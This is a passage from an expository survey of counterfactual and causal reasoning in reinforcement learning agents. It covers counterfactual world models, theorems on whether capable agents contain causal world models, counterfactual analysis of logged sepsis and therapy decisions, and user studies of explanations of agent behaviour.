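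The edits preserved most of the original episode's randomness. Where a new obstacle came into view, the average pixel error was 2.34 with the counterfactual model and 9.57 with the ordinary one, on a scale from 0 to 255.

Here are the results of training, with averages and standard deviations over 15 runs:

| Method | Source of the alternatives | Collisions per obstacle | Decisions survived |
|---|---|---|---|
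| RLB | Simulator, same luck | 3.29% ± 0.36 | 113.9 ± 7.9 |
| RLB | Counterfactual world model | 3.77% ± 1.15 | 109.0 ± 18.9 |
| RLOO | Simulator, new luck | 7.31% ± 14.21 | 103.6 ± 29.0 |
| RLOO | Ordinary world model | 7.89% ± 14.10 | 97.5 ± 28.2 |

The counterfactual model halved the average collision rate, but this average is misleading because results varied widely between runs. A standard deviation almost twice the mean suggests that one or a few runs failed badly. For example, 14 runs with a collision rate of about 4% and one with about 59% would give the ordinary world model's figures. The difference between the two averages is 4.1 points, only slightly larger than its standard error of about 3.7. The experiment suggests that counterfactual replays prevent occasional training failures, but 15 runs are too few to establish this, and a typical run may have improved very little.

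PPO, a widely used algorithm, had a collision rate of 3.27% ± 0.86 without any model of the game, so Kim and colleagues' method did not make the agent play better than a standard method. It needed fewer real episodes than RLB in the simulator, because three of the four episodes in each group were imagined, but it took 75 minutes for every 100 updates instead of about 7.

The inversion was also imperfect. In replays of eight decisions, about 10% of frames had a missing or an invented obstacle. The recovered noise should contain only chance, but a classifier could identify the agent's real action from it 98% of the time. If that information reached the imagined returns, the baseline would depend on the action and the updates would be biased. Kim and colleagues found no sign that the edited frames contained more information about the action than the scene already revealed, and the average update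 still pointed in almost the right direction.

The experiments also included two longer tasks from earlier work on credit assignment, with five runs of each. In one, the agent makes choices in several contexts and sees the result of each choice only when it returns to that context. RLB with a counterfactual model succeeded 99.99% of the time, compared with 93.6% for RLOO with an ordinary world model. In the other, the agent has to pick up a key long before it reaches a door, and collects unrelated random rewards on the way. RLB with a counterfactual model succeeded 98.2% of the time and PPO 98.1%.

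All of these environments are simple. The theory also assumes that the noise is independent across steps, so it doesn't cover a hidden condition that lasts, such as the goalkeeper's fitness in the earlier example. Kim and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

### When the particular answer matters

A mechanism that is wrong about every late morning can still be used to train a policy, but not to explain why a particular delivery was late. Other counterfactual models are designed to predict what would have happened in a particular case. In CWMDT, a 2025 video model by Kim and colleagues, a language model changes a description of the scene and a diffusion model generates video from the new description. Earlier video models learned from paired clips to predict how objects would have moved if they had started in a different arrangement.

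*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) instead makes an assumption about physics. In its main example, a boat chooses a heading while an unseen current pushes it. The paper estimates where another heading would have taken the boat by

actual outcome + prediction for the other heading − prediction for the actual heading.

Suppose an ordinary world model predicts that the boat will end up 10 metres east on its actual heading and 4 metres east on another. The boat ends up 7 metres east, so the current pushed it 3 metres west of the prediction. Applying the same shift to the other heading gives an estimate of 4 − 3 = 1 metre east. This method needs no paired runs or extra training.

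The estimate is exact if the current adds the same push regardless of heading. This is nearly true over short times when the action and the disturbance act as separate forces, because each affects the other only through the small movement it has already caused. The paper proves that, in this case, the unexplained share of the disturbance's variance shrinks with the square of the time step.

In four simulated environments, the method explained 86–96% of the variance in the true counterfactual outcomes, while the same world models without the correction explained 38–46%. In 35–69% of cases, the method also found, after the event, an action that would have reached the goal. A planner that knew the true simulator but not the observed outcome succeeded in only 14–23% of cases, so observing the disturbance once helped more than knowing the rules perfectly.

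The method fails when its assumption is false. A worn motor that delivers only part of each command makes the disturbance depend on the action, and a collision makes the outcome jump. The delivery robot's outcome also jumps, from on time to late. If the robot took the short route one morning and was late, the formula gives the long route an on-time probability of 0 + 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, which is impossible.

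## Whether training alone gives an agent causal and counterfactual reasoning

In the experiments so far, designers usually built in a backward or counterfactual model. Another option is to train an agent on enough tasks and let it acquire whatever model it needs. Researchers have long disagreed about whether it needs one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent can behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses. Others often cite the good regulator theorem of 1970 as proof that every good controller contains a model of the system it controls, but the theorem allows a controller that does the same thing in every state. Two newer theorems reach a clearer conclusion under much stronger assumptions about what the agent can do.

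### Agents that adapt to changes

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model.

In their setting, the payoff of a decision depends on variables such as snow and traffic. A graph shows which variables directly affect which others, and each variable has a probability distribution for every combination of values of its direct causes. Someone changes the environment, for example by fixing a variable, shifting its value, or choosing at random between two such changes. The agent knows the change and has to decide well without further practice. If it decides optimally after every such change, its decisions are enough to work out the graph and the probabilities for all the variables that influence the payoff.

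The proof uses the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose the short route is worth 1 to the delivery robot on a clear road and 0 in a jam, while the long route is always worth 0.6. To find the probability p that snow leads to a jam, we ask the robot to choose a route for a morning when it will snow with probability q and we will keep the roads clear if it doesn't. The short route is then worth 1 − qp on average. If the robot switches to the long route at q = 0.57, the two routes are equally good there, so 1 − 0.57p = 0.6 and p is about 0.7. If a similar test for mornings without snow gives a jam probability of 0.1, snow causes jams. The full proof repeats this for every variable while fixing the others, and it works even for variables that the agent never observes.

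If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be lost. The theorem also has rare exceptions, such as when a variable affects how much the payoff varies but not its average. Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden variables, and showed that it can recover the causal model from the agent's decisions.

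The original theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its payoff. This holds for a program that labels images but not for most reinforcement learning. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change their environment, including agents that make a series of decisions without seeing the full state.

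### Agents that reach many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal instead. The agent sees the full state, and the environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is its number of steps. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

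The agent's choices then determine an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For example, if P is 0.8 and n is 101, the error is at most 0.057 for a perfect agent and 0.08 for one that succeeds only half as often as it could. For a rare event with a P of 0.001, the error can be up to 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself, so an agent can do well without knowing much about such events.

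The proof again uses a switch. Suppose the robot has to take the short route ten times. Before it starts, it must commit either to being on time at most r times or to being on time more than r times. It succeeds if the count turns out as it chose. The short route is on time with probability 0.8, so the chances are:

| r | On time at most r times | On time more than r times | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
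| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 | More than 6 |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.68 | More than 7 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most 8 |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.11 | At most 9 |

A perfect agent switches at r = 8, which gives a probability estimate of 8.5/11, or about 0.77. With 100 trips it would switch at r = 80, and the estimate would be 80.5/101, or about 0.80. An agent with a failure rate δ of 0.4 could make the wrong choice at r = 8, where the chances are fairly close, but not at r = 7.

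An agent that pursues only immediate goals doesn't need to know these probabilities. To choose the better route for one trip, the robot only has to know that the short route is on time more often. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can derive any useful bounds on the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices.

They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. Even so, the average error of the recovered model fell as the agents learned to reach deeper goals, roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Good average performance was therefore enough for the method to work in this small environment.

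The second theorem requires less causal knowledge than the first. Suppose the state records whether a road is closed and whether traffic is jammed. The closure may have caused the jam, or the police may have closed the road because of the jam. A robot can plan its deliveries using the probability of each combination, without knowing which explanation is right. But if someone reopens the road, the robot needs to know which explanation is right to predict what will happen to the traffic.

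### How much do ordinary agents need to know?

Most reinforcement learning agents learn to maximise a single reward, so neither theorem applies to them directly. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate how much an optimal policy for one reward reveals about its environment, in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*. They assume that all transition probabilities are equally plausible at the outset. With n states and m actions, the policy provides exactly n log m bits of information. For the 20 states and 5 actions in the earlier experiment, that is about 46 bits, while a full model has 1,900 independent transition probabilities. An agent can therefore perform its one task optimally while containing only a small part of a world model.

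Harwood and colleagues also consider the goals in the 2025 theorem unnatural, because being good at them amounts to modelling individual transition probabilities. The robot's choice between "at most eight" and "more than eight" is close to directly estimating how often the short route is on time. The theorem is still informative about agents that can follow arbitrary instructions of this kind, but few agents need that ability.

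Later work relaxes some of the other assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or don't see the full state, and shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average over a set of test goals. Nayebi proves that an agent that can't see the full state also needs memory. If two histories end with the same observation but call for opposite bets, an agent that often treats them alike must lose some of those bets. In the earlier game, a player must remember evidence about the goalkeeper's fitness to bet well on whether the next shot will go in.

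In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that the uniform guarantee in the 2025 theorem is too demanding. They prove that any imperfect agent that chooses its actions without randomness, using only the current state and goal, falls below any fixed success standard on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore test an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. If the agent makes no mistakes on those goals, ten attempts are enough to bring the error below 0.05. However, their procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can check what an agent knows about a familiar environment but can't map an unfamiliar one.

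### Does the agent use the model?

Even if an outsider can reconstruct a world model from an agent's choices, the agent may not use that model to make them. An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, argues that the phrase "world model" is therefore misleading. The phrase suggests that the agent consults an internal representation of the world, but the 2024 theorem concerns behaviour. A huge table listing the right action for every goal would satisfy the 2025 theorem without ever predicting anything. Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They prove that the policy contains the information in the model, but do not claim that the agent plans with it.

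The post also points out that the agent in the 2024 theorem knows directly what has changed, while a real agent has to find out through its senses. Richens and Everitt anticipated this objection. They argue that adapting to a known change is easier than adapting to an unknown one, so an agent that can adapt to unknown changes must have at least the knowledge that the theorem's agent has.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) lists recovering an agent's world model from its behaviour as an open problem, and notes that the method for the 2024 theorem needs unlimited, exact answers from the agent. It also raises the question of whose concepts the recovered model would use, since an agent may divide the world into different variables than we do.

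Both theorems assume an agent that already performs well, but don't guarantee that training will produce one. Richens and Everitt stress that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't determine, and therefore can't adapt in the way the theorem requires. An agent that learns only from the clinic's records, without the patients' ages, is in this position.

A designer may still gain by supplying the causal structure. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compares world models that have the correct causal graph with models that don't. On matched data, the graph made no difference to prediction errors in new conditions when the models observed the full state. The graph helped when they observed only part of the state, and when the layout of the environment changed.

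### Why good performance does not produce hindsight

The recovered models are enough to answer what-if questions but not, in general, hindsight questions. Nayebi proves that this limit remains even if the recovered transition probabilities are exact.

The delivery robot shows why better performance doesn't give an agent counterfactual reasoning. The robot takes only one route each morning, and each day's delays are independent of the last, so the best policy for every goal in the 2025 theorem is the same however delays on the two routes are related. An agent could be perfect at all these goals without being able to work out whether the long route would have been on time this morning, and training doesn't favour one answer over another.

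The situation changes if the reward depends on the luck of a past episode. Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues created such a task in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019). They trained a recurrent neural network, which can carry information from one step to the next, on many small causal problems. This is called *meta-learning* because the network learns how to solve new problems of the same kind.

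Each problem was a graph of five variables, each a weighted sum of its direct causes plus random noise. The agent first gathered information for a few steps. The experimenters then forced one variable to a low value, and the agent had to pick the variable that would now be highest. Its reward was the value of the variable it picked. The graph changed from problem to problem, so the agent couldn't memorise the answers.

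The researchers used three conditions:

- In the observational condition, the agent only watched the variables. It learned to draw some causal conclusions from what it saw, and did better than correlations alone would allow.
- In the interventional condition, it saw what happened when variables were set from outside, and in one version it learned to choose informative experiments itself.
- In the counterfactual condition, the final test reused the noise from the last step of the information phase. Agents earned more here than agents that could only work out the average effect of the intervention.

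For example, suppose two variables both have an expected value of 0 in the final test. In the step just before it, the first was 0.3 above the value its causes predicted and the second was 0.1 below. The first is the better choice if the test reuses the noise from that step, whereas the agent could only guess if the noise were new.

This is real hindsight reasoning, learned from reward alone. But the simulator replayed the same noise with a different intervention and rewarded the agent according to the result, which the delivery robot's training lacks. In every problem, the noise was also added to each variable, so subtracting the prediction from the observation reveals it exactly. The experiment doesn't show that an agent could learn hindsight from episodes that happen only once, or that this skill would transfer to a world where noise works differently.

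### Learning to experiment by watching

An agent may be able to learn how to find causes without acting during training. In *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues trained agents to imitate recordings of an expert that first experimented to find out which variables affected which, then used the results to reach a goal. When the agents could act for themselves at test time, they discovered and used causal links that had never appeared in the recordings, and experimented successfully on new sets of variables.

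The agents couldn't learn a causal link from recordings that didn't contain it, but they did learn a strategy from those recordings, which was to run an experiment and act on the outcome.

In a more complex environment with visual input, this worked with the help of explanations in ordinary language. Explanations mattered most when the training data were perfectly confounded. If the rewarded object is always both the only red one and the only round one, an agent can't tell from the rewards whether colour or shape matters, but an explanation such as "this is correct because it is the only red object" identifies colour as the relevant feature. Agents that learned with explanations could generalise correctly from such data.

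A language model trained only to predict the next word could also apply an experimental strategy to new problems after seeing a few examples in its prompt, if those examples included explanations and reasoning. These results concern the effects of interventions rather than counterfactual reasoning about past events.

### Written questions and real episodes

Developers now train many language models with *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers to problems with known solutions. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) applies RLVR to probability questions about causal graphs at each of Pearl's three levels. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on questions from different levels, then tested them on the levels used in their training and on others.

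Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) generalized better than imitation of worked solutions, both within and between levels, but only for some combinations of model size and training level. This advantage depended on how well the model could reason before training. Models that could already reason well enough learned better ways of summing over unknown variables and made fewer errors in intermediate calculations, with the largest gains on complicated questions. Training therefore seems to have improved an existing ability more than it created a new one.

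*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) tests abduction separately by turning questions into computer code. For example, suppose a program adds a hidden number to its input and returns 7 for an input of 3. To work out what it would have returned for an input of 5, the solver must first infer that the hidden number is 4 and then calculate 9. If the question reveals the hidden number, it requires only an intervention. Accuracy was 25 to 40% lower on the counterfactual questions than on the interventional ones, even for strong models of the time such as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

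The researchers then trained Qwen models on programs with if–else conditions. Imitating a stronger model's solutions helped on similar programs but made the models worse at counterfactual maths word problems. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on code to between 1.5 and 2 times the original model's and also improved performance on the word problems, so the skill transferred to new kinds of written problem.

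Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning*, use counterfactuals to help a model answer ordinary questions. They train one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model to write altered versions of a case, for instance with a scan result removed. A second, unchanged copy reads these and reconsiders its answer to the original case. With about 3,000 training examples, this method predicted deaths in hospital almost as accurately as a model trained directly on 41,886. They measure success by whether the answer to the original case improves, so the result doesn't show that the model can correctly predict what would have happened in the altered case.

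None of these three studies tests whether the model can answer hindsight questions about its own episodes as an agent. Such questions are harder in that the agent must supply the mechanism itself. The code problem includes the program, so the solver knows exactly how the hidden number affects the output, whereas an agent looking back at a failed delivery or web search has only a record of what it did and saw. Practice on written problems can teach the agent the steps of a counterfactual calculation, but not which mechanism to assume.

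## Studies of logged decisions that cannot be replayed

Hospital records, like an agent's log, show only what happened after the decisions that were made, and nobody can go back and treat a patient differently. Researchers have still tried to work out whether other decisions would have helped particular patients. Much of this work concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors treat with a long series of decisions.

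### A policy that looked better than the doctor's

Oberst and Sontag wanted a way to check a treatment policy learned from records before anyone used it. They tested their idea on simulated patients so they could measure how good the policy really was.

Each simulated patient has four vital signs: heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose. At each step, the doctor can use antibiotics, a ventilator and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The patient dies if at least three signs are abnormal at once, and goes home when all four are normal and all treatment has stopped. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more.

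The simulated doctor knew all of this and followed the best policy, except that it took a random action 5% of the time. The researchers recorded 1,000 patients for up to 20 steps each, then deleted glucose and diabetes from the records. They used the remaining data to learn a model and a new policy, and they expected the new policy to be worse than the doctor's because it was based on less information.

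The new policy scored higher than the doctor's on two standard checks, one that reweighted the recorded patients to match the new policy's choices and one that simulated new patients with the learned model. But it did worse than the doctor's when the researchers ran it in the original simulator. A hospital could make that comparison only by trying the policy on patients. Replaying the recorded patients with the Gumbel-max model gave a similarly inflated estimate, because the counterfactual outcomes for recorded patients average out to the model's predictions for new patients.

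The replays were more useful for choosing which patients to examine. The researchers replayed each patient five times under the new policy. About 10% of the patients had died but, according to the model, would probably have lived. One of these patients had dangerously low glucose at several points when the new policy would have stopped treatment, yet all five replays ended in discharge. The model had no information about glucose, and it had learned that patients usually go home if treatment stops when the other three signs are normal.

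The replays were therefore wrong about this patient. A doctor could find the glucose reading that revealed the mistake in the patient's full chart. The method can help doctors choose which charts to read, but it can't replace a chart that contains information the model lacks.

### Finding the few changes that matter most

A doctor reviewing a case may want to know which few decisions mattered, rather than how an entirely different policy would have performed. In *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021) search for the best course of action that differs from the one actually taken in at most k decisions.

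Suppose a patient arrives unstable, gets a low dose of a drug on each of three days, and is still unstable at the end of each day. The doctor could have given a high dose instead. Each day that ends with the patient stable counts as 1. After taking account of how each day really went, a causal model gives these chances that the day would have ended with the patient stable:

| State and dose | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
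|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable, low dose (what happened) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unstable, high dose | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Stable, low dose | – | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Stable, high dose | – | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If k is 1, the search works backward from the last day:

1. *Day 3.* With no change left, an unstable patient can expect 0 and a stable one 0.8. With one change left, an unstable patient can expect 0.7.
2. *Day 2.* With no change left, an unstable patient can expect 0 and a stable one 0.8 × (1 + 0.8) = 1.44. If the patient is unstable and one change is left, using it now gives 0.6 × (1 + 0.8) = 1.08, and saving it for day 3 gives 0.7. Using it is better.
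3. *Day 1.* Using the change now gives 0.4 × (1 + 1.44) = 0.98. Waiting gives 1.08.

The best single change is therefore a high dose on day 2. A high dose on day 3 is more likely to work, but it would improve only one day.

In general, let h(s, r, c) be the highest average reward from state s over the last r steps with at most c changes. It is the larger of two values:

- *Keep the real action:* its reward plus the average of h(s′, r − 1, c) over the next states s′.
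- *Change it:* the best result, over all other actions, of the reward plus the average of h(s′, r − 1, c − 1).

If k is 2, the best plan depends on how the imagined patient responds. It gives one high dose on day 1 and a second on day 2 if the patient is still unstable, or on day 3 otherwise. This plan raises the expected number of stable days to 1.71. The algorithm therefore returns a policy, which can produce several explanations of the same episode.

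Lally and colleagues (2026) run a similar search but assume the worst value in each probability's range. Suppose the chance for a high dose on day 2 could be anything from 0.3 to 0.9, and the other chances stay the same. Changing day 2 then guarantees only 0.3 × 1.8 = 0.54 stable days, so the search chooses day 1 instead.

### Therapy sessions and intensive care

Tsirtsis and colleagues applied their search to 73 patients from a trial of depression treatments, each of whom had 10 to 20 weekly sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. The state was one of five levels of severity, and the action was the session's theme. With the themes of up to three sessions changed, the predicted improvement was modest for most patients and exceeded 3% for a fifth of patients.

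For one patient, the predicted improvement was 9.5%. The suggested changes often replaced cognitive restructuring, which works on negative thoughts, with behavioural activation, which encourages rewarding activities. These changes were most common around the time the patient began to get worse. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the trial found this sensible, because restructuring is hard to use when symptoms are severe. Her opinion supports the advice as general practice, but it can't show that this patient would have done better.

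*Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2023) extended the search to states made up of continuous measurements. It used data on 15,992 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. Every four hours, doctors chose among 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors. The goal was a lower SOFA score, which measures organ failure.

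Their model calculates each new measurement as a prediction plus a noise term multiplied by a spread. Suppose it predicts a SOFA score of 8 with a spread of 2, and the patient scores 9, so the noise term is 0.5. If the prediction for another dose is 6 with a spread of 1, the same noise term means the patient would have scored 6.5 on that dose. If we accept the form of the equations, the data determine this answer. But like the robot's shared U, that form assumes that a patient who does worse than expected on one dose would also do worse than expected on another, and we can't confirm this from the records.

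Finding the best sequence is NP-hard when states are continuous. The researchers used A* search, which explores the most promising sequences first, using an optimistic estimate of the outcome each could still lead to. With 12 steps and up to three changes, there are over three million possible sequences, but the search took about as much work as checking 7,355.

The median predicted improvement in the total SOFA score was 5%. For 176 patients, about 1%, it was at least 15%. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez conclude that most treatment was close to optimal even in hindsight, and suggest that experts examine the extreme cases.

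These improvements are not evidence that either search works. Both searches can keep all the real decisions, so the predicted improvement is never negative. They also pick the best of many sequences, which favours those whose benefits the model overestimates. A large predicted improvement may therefore result from poor treatment or a faulty model, as with the low-glucose patient, and a small one from good treatment or a model that underestimates what treatment can do.

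### Would screening have saved her?

Haugh and Singal consider a case that a court might hear, in which an insurer wrongly refused to pay for a woman's mammograms and she died of breast cancer. They ask how likely it is that she would have lived with regular screening. Their model follows the disease in six-month periods and includes undiagnosed stages. Its probabilities come from real data, but the two patients they analyse are invented.

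The first patient has a clear scan, then no scans, and dies without a diagnosis. Under every mechanism that fits the model, the probability that screening would have saved her is above 0.85. The range is about 10 percentage points wide without further assumptions and about 5 if stability is assumed. It shrinks to about 1 point under the assumption that earlier detection and treatment can never make a patient's outcome worse.

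The second patient's history is the same, except that a scan finds invasive cancer one period before her death and treatment begins. For her, the lower limit is close to 0, and the range is wide without the extra assumptions. In the model, invasive cancer kills about 15% of untreated patients within six months, compared with 1% of treated patients. Her death despite treatment suggests an aggressive tumour that earlier treatment might not have stopped either. A calculation that ignores the patients' histories gives a probability close to 1 for both women, because few women die of breast cancer in any five-year period.

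Haugh and Singal prefer to justify such assumptions with medical knowledge. In one of their examples, the probabilities of a bad, better and best outcome are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 without treatment, and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 with it. Stability allows for the possibility that a patient who had the "better" outcome without treatment would have had the bad one with it, even if doctors know that the treatment never does harm.

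### Causes missing from the record

All these methods assume that there are no hidden confounders, like age in the clinic's records. Oberst and Sontag deliberately broke this assumption by deleting glucose and diabetes from their data. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that doctors in real intensive care also act on cues they don't record, such as a patient's appearance.

For example, suppose half of all patients are frail. Doctors can see this, but the record doesn't include it. They give a drug to 90% of frail patients and 10% of the others, with these death rates:

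| Patients | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Frail | 40% | 50% |
| Not frail | 5% | 10% |
| All patients in the record | 36.5% | 14% |

The drug lowers the death rate in both groups, but in the record it appears to raise the death rate because most of the patients who get it are frail. For a patient who received the drug and died, applying the range formula from the earlier section to the recorded death rates gives a probability between 0.62 and 1 that the patient would have lived without the drug. If the drug never kills anyone who would otherwise live, the true probability is 0.

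A range that covers every mechanism can still exclude the true value, because it allows for every way of linking the two outcomes but assumes that the recorded probabilities are the drug's real effects. The formulas of Lally and colleagues make the same assumption, and the influence limits of Kazemi and colleagues don't correct the probabilities either.

*Sensitivity analysis* addresses this problem more directly. The analyst states how strongly unrecorded information might have influenced treatment and calculates a range of results. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) expresses this strength as a number Γ, which equals 1 if nothing is hidden. In a common version, Γ limits the factor by which hidden information can change the odds of treatment. In the example, the true factor is 9, because the odds are even overall but 9 to 1 for frail patients.

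| Γ | Death rate with the drug | Death rate without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.5% | 14% |
| 2 | 27–52% | 11–21% |
| 9 | 20–65% | 8–52% |

An analyst who set Γ to 2 would still conclude that the drug kills. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a narrow range as a sign that the estimate is trustworthy, but this is true only if Γ is large enough, which an analyst can't determine from the record.

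### Checking answers that nobody can observe

*CAETC* (2026) introduces a method for predicting the effects of treatment over time. Because real patient data contain no counterfactual outcomes, the paper tests the method on MIMIC-III by measuring how well it predicts outcomes under the treatments patients actually received. Good predictions don't rule out hidden confounding. A model that learned the death rates of 36.5% and 14% would predict the recorded outcomes as well as the data allow and still be wrong about the drug's effect.

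Researchers can also combine real patient records with invented outcomes. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) takes the records of 3,000 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the database, and calculates their outcomes with a formula. Because the researchers then know the exact result of every treatment strategy, they can test whether a method finds the right answer in this artificial setting. They cannot test whether the formula describes how real patients respond.

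*Organ-Agents* (2025) simulates early fluids for sepsis patients who had received them late, and late fluids for those who had received them early. It compares each simulated group with similar real patients who had been treated that way, and concludes that the simulator has strong counterfactual abilities. However, the researchers could match patients only on recorded characteristics. If doctors gave fluids sooner to patients who looked worse in ways the records missed, the simulator and the comparison could share the same error. Groups can also match on average when the predictions for individual patients are wrong.

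*Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data* (2026) left treatment choices out of its simulations of COVID-19 patients, partly because there is still no widely accepted way to evaluate such predictions.

Even from a randomised trial, which removes hidden confounding, *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) can derive only bounds on how often one treatment would have been better than another for the same patient. A trial of the drug in the example would find death rates of 22.5% with it and 30% without it, which corrects the mistake about its average effect. But for the patient who took the drug and died, the probability of surviving without it could still be anything from 0 to 1.

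## User studies of explanations of an agent's behaviour

An explanation of an agent's choice is *faithful* if it reflects what actually determined the choice. Developers can test this by putting the agent in different states and comparing its behaviour with the explanation. Whether the explanation helps people is a separate question. To study it, researchers usually ask participants to predict the agent's next action, or to rate how satisfied they are with the explanation and how much they trust the agent.

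### Contrasting two causal chains

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, build explanations from an *action influence model*, a structural causal model in which every arrow is associated with an action. For example, the number of barracks affects the number of soldiers only when the agent trains soldiers. The researchers draw the arrows by hand and estimate the equations from the agent's experience during training.

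Their main test uses a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build a base, raise an army and attack. The agent can build a supply depot or a barracks, train soldiers, or attack. If it builds a supply depot, a user might ask, "Why not a barracks?"

1. Follow the arrows from the depot. More depots allow a larger army, which destroys more enemy units and buildings, and this earns the reward.
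2. Follow the arrows from the barracks. They also lead through the army to the same reward.
3. Use the equations to estimate when a barracks would be the better choice. The agent has 12 workers, 1 depot, 2 barracks and 22 soldiers. The estimated conditions are the same except that there are 3 depots.
4. Report the difference and the goal. The agent builds a depot to have more depots, because it aims to destroy more units and buildings.

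The final wording replaces "1 instead of 3" with "more", which leaves out the number a user would need to predict when the agent will switch. The calculation doesn't use any later outcome, so the explanation is a what-if answer, not a hindsight counterfactual.

In the user study, 120 people in four equal groups watched clips of the game. One group got no explanations, and another was told that an action was likely to increase some relevant variable. The other two could ask "why" and "why not", and one got simple causal explanations while the other got more detailed ones. Everyone then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. If we count "I don't know" as wrong, people were right 68% of the time with simple causal explanations, 63% with detailed ones, 56% with statements about relevant variables and 53% with no explanations. The simple causal explanations were significantly better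 than statements about relevant variables and than no explanations, but the detailed ones were not.

Participants also rated the simple causal explanations as significantly more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the relevant-variable ones. Trust did not differ significantly on any of the four measures. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may take more interaction to develop, or that their agent wasn't a trustworthy player.

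### Actions that make later actions possible

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out a weakness in this approach. The equations describe the environment, so they explain why an action would be a good idea, not why the agent chose it. The paper adds a decision tree trained to imitate the agent. The explanation then uses only variables that are on both the tree's decision path and the causal chain.

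It also adds a *distal action*, the later action that depends most on the present one. The idea came from a study in which 30 people wrote 240 explanations of the StarCraft agent's behaviour and often mentioned what the agent would do next. A neural network learns to predict the distal action from the agent's past behaviour. If a user asks why the agent is training soldiers instead of building a barracks, the answer is now that the agent has fewer than the optimal 18 soldiers, and that training more will make an attack possible.

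In a study with 90 people, each participant did three tasks, with a different kind of explanation for each. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Task | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight an enemy | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescue a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Build something together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Distal explanations were significantly better than no explanation in every task, but significantly better than causal explanations only in the joint task. In that task, participants had to choose their own next action to support the agent, so knowing what the agent would do later probably helped. The ratings also showed a clear preference for distal explanations only in the joint task.

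The results also weaken the case for the original causal explanations, which were significantly better than no explanation only in the fighting task, and only on one of the paper's two statistical tests. Both methods need someone to draw a correct causal graph, which may be infeasible in larger environments.

### Showing the state that the agent expected

Users who are surprised by an agent often know what they wanted it to do instead. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* describes how to generate a state of the world in which the agent would have done it. A forward world model first predicts what the user's preferred action would lead to from the present state. A reverse world model then takes that action and the predicted result and generates a state that could have come before. The reverse model is needed because the forward model starts from the present state,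 in which the agent chose something else.

The researchers used DreamerV3, an agent that learns a forward world model and trains its policy inside it. They trained the reverse model alongside the agent on the same stored experience, but removed the rewards, reversed each sequence, and paired each state with the action that had led to it. The reverse model learned to reconstruct the image of the previous state.

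A backward model depends on the agent's policy, which is an advantage here because the user is asking about that policy. The model tends to generate states in which the agent took the preferred action during training, but this doesn't guarantee that the agent would take it in the generated state. Running the policy on that state would show whether it does. The paper doesn't report this check.

Seventy people watched agents fail to make coffee from fictional recipes in a simulated kitchen. The agents had trained in a fixed layout, and the researchers had then moved, blocked or removed one object. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 people also saw the generated pictures. Participants had to pick the object and what had happened to it from 16 combinations. Those who saw the pictures were right 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the others. They also reported significantly more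 satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort, and took about as long.

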